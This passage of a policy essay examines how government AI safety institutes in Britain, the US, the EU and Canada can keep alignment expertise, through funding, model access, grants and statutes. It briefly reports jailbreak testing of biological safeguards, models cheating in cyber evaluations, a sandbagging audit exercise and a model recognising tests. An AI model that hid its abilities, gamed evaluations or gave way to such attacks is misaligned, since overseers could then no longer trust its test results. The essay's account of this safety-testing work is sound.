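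Meanwhile, the centre's work has become more important. Its scientists test unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, and it has a role in the administration's plans for testing models before deployment. In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to two presidential advisers, according to The Information, as relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Former officials told AP in November that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hope the closer connection will bring it more funding.

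Both could happen, but the immediate problem for preserving expertise is that a unit this small can hardly spare three senior people. If it also publishes nothing, outside researchers cannot learn its methods or judge whether its staff are still competent.

### Brussels, Ottawa and the international network

The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024, and by 2025 the office employed more than 125 people, many of them in legal and policy jobs. The office has the firmest mandate of any of these bodies because the EU's AI Act gives it legal duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

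A legal duty does not guarantee practised staff. In 2025 the office invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with technical safety work. This may be a sensible way to get scarce skills quickly, but the contractors will get much of the practice, and the office needs enough experts of its own to judge what it buys. Britain lost the ability to judge the submarines it was buying when it cut its staff at the Barrow yard.

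Canada founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It funds university research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, so some of the expertise stays with people who would have academic jobs anyway.

| Body | Founded | Funding | Can it demand access to a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million promised in 2026 | No |
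| US centre (CAISSI) | 2023 | About $10 million a year | No |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Part of the Commission's budget | Yes, through the Commission |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | C$50 million over five years | No |

These four governments and six others, including Japan, Singapore and Kenya, formed an international network in 2024. Its members have tested models together, which lets a small institute learn from a larger one. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name, and Britain became its coordinator. The network offers some protection if one country loses interest, but it depends on its members' staff, and most members are small.

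### What the institutes' staff practise

In May 2026, four experts at the British institute tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax, and when it refused, they tried a custom algorithm, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This kind of work easily passes the four-part test because the experts do it often, on current models, and can see at once whether an attack has worked.

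They also find out when their methods stop working. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said it had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But experts needed about ten minutes to find a general method of attack on one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Someone who had left the institute before the second model appeared would have badly underestimated how hard the job had become.

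Hacking is another regular subject, and in 2026 UK AISI published an evaluation of open-weight models' cyber abilities. In a typical test, staff build a practice network with known weaknesses and let a model attack it. They record how far the model gets, then read the transcript to see whether it failed through lack of skill, misunderstood the task or cheated. Reading the transcript takes some of the same judgement as an alignment audit.

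Testers get weaker feedback when they look for misalignment itself, unless someone has planted the flaw. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group from the institute and its partners trained some models to hide their abilities, and another group tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. It is better to learn this in an exercise than in a real investigation, and few other public employees anywhere get such practice.

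The institutes' staff get much less practice in building and repairing commercial models. They do not train frontier models, since one large training run can cost more than the British institute's annual budget. They can fine-tune an open-weight model, but they do not normally redesign a commercial model's training or reward system. A government tester might have noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised tests, but would not ordinarily have had the data or authority to repair the model as Anthropic's researchers did. Most new alignment methods therefore still come from companies, universities and non-profits.

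Public researchers do practise advising a government under uncertainty. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed the prime minister on the growing risks at the end of November 2026. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and asked the institute to publish it. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

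A research reserve needs somebody who can recognise an emergency and persuade others to act. An institute with access to ministers could probably do this faster than a private funder. That access also gives ministers influence over what the public hears, so a funder should not make the institute the only body that can call up a reserve.

### Access on the companies' terms

Outside the EU, the institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Kyle told Parliament in 2025 that the British institute's work was based on partnerships with the leading companies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The companies also benefit from the testing. In a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute's tests had identified many weaknesses in AI models, and named OpenAI among the developers concerned (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

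Members of Parliament have repeatedly asked whether the voluntary approach is enough. In May 2026 Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's pre-release testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the approach. The minister replied that the law already covered some of the images and that discussions of further policy were continuing, according to Westminster Brief. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In December Burnham was still asking the companies to be transparent, although he also wanted international agreement to let independent experts check on them.

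The depth of access matters as much as its timing. An institute that can only send questions to a model would be in the same position as the team that failed in Anthropic's 2025 contest.

Companies could also give the institutes shallower access to their models as concern about alignment declined. Preparing models for outside testers takes staff time, and companies would have less reason to spend it if everyone expected the tests to find nothing. The institutes could keep practising on open-weight models, which no company can take back. That would preserve most of the auditing skill, though these models might differ from the ones that caused the next emergency.

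### How good news could weaken an institute

Public budgets depend more on events than supporters of the institutes assume. AFP links the extra £120 million for Britain's institute, a budget increase of half, to concern about security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Several years without such incidents could presumably lead to cuts.

Even if alignment proved easy, an institute would be more likely to stay open than to close completely. It would still have plenty to do, because an AI system that faithfully does what its user wants can help a criminal write malware or a terrorist make a weapon. But its managers might move the alignment researchers to those subjects. The headcount and budget would stay the same, so nobody outside would notice that a skill was disappearing. The nuclear testers lost much of their skill in containment this way while their laboratories stayed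 open.

The British settlement does not prevent such a change, because it funds "current operations" without listing them. DSIT also reserves the right to move money between programmes and to "deprioritise investment" that does not produce the expected results. An alignment team that looks for hidden aims and finds none could have trouble showing any results.

Low pay makes the loss of expertise harder to reverse. An institute can attract experts at half their market salary while the subject seems urgent, but fewer would accept that pay to monitor a problem that most people considered solved.

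### The replacement of Public Health England

Ministers can also reorganise an expert body when they need it most. Public Health England (PHE) ran specialist infectious-disease laboratories and advised the government when COVID-19 arrived. In August 2020, between the first two waves of the pandemic, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that he would replace PHE. The UK Health Security Agency, which became fully operational in October 2021, took over PHE's work on infectious disease, and other bodies took over its work on problems such as smoking and obesity.

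Many of PHE's scientists moved to the new agency with their laboratories, so the reorganisation probably destroyed little practised skill. The best-documented damage was administrative. The head of the National Audit Office could not give an opinion on the new agency's first accounts because the agency had not supplied enough evidence to support them. The reorganisation must also have taken up managers' time during an emergency, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

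An AI institute could face the same treatment. If it had reported for years that models looked safe and then turned out to be wrong, ministers would have an obvious organisation to blame. They might replace it in the months when they most needed its staff to concentrate on the models.

PHE's history also shows the limits of legal protection. PHE was an executive agency, so the government could announce its end without first passing a law. Its main predecessor, the Health Protection Agency, was founded under a 2004 Act, but Parliament abolished it with another Act in 2012.

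### Ways to make the expertise last

A statute is still worth having, because it makes closure slower and more public. Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law to make the American centre a permanent unit of NIST. Such a law might have protected the centre from some of the changes of 2026. It would help more if it named the skills the centre must keep in use, as Congress did for weapons design in 2015. For alignment, it could require staff each year to investigate at least one model with a planted flaw and publish how well they did.

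Multi-year funding settlements help institutes keep expertise if part of the money is reserved for a specific purpose. Ten senior alignment posts at the top of the British institute's 2025 pay scale would cost £1.45 million a year before pensions and computing. That is about 2.4% of its planned budget, a small enough share to protect even in a bad budget year. Ministers could still cancel the arrangement, but they would have to do so openly.

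Secondments could provide the practice that institutes lack. A government researcher who spent a year on a company's training team would learn how it builds reward systems and corrects faults in a large model, and company staff could work at the institute in return. But these exchanges can create conflicts of interest. Burns lost the American post because of a previous job. In Britain, the Commons science committee objected when Matt Clifford planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. An institute could reduce the problem by barring returning staff from work on their host company's models for a fixed period, which would be easier with 100 technical staff than with 20.

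Grants keep people in practice outside the institute. The Alignment Project started with £15 million in July 2025. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects, in eight countries. If the whole sum went to those projects, each would receive an average of £450,000, enough to employ one or two researchers for several years at university salaries. The Canadian institute is a partner, and the companies that support the fund include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The university groups could therefore survive a cut at the institute, but part of their money depends on the companies' continued interest.

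The institute's smaller Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000, and DSIT gave priority to proposals that would not go ahead without its support, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. This rule would suit a field in decline because it directs public money to work that other funders have abandoned. However, both funds pay for temporary projects, and a group may break up when its grant runs out. The institute could make longer grants to a few groups on condition that they join its yearly exercise. Officials would also learn from the exercise which university teams they could rely on in an emergency.
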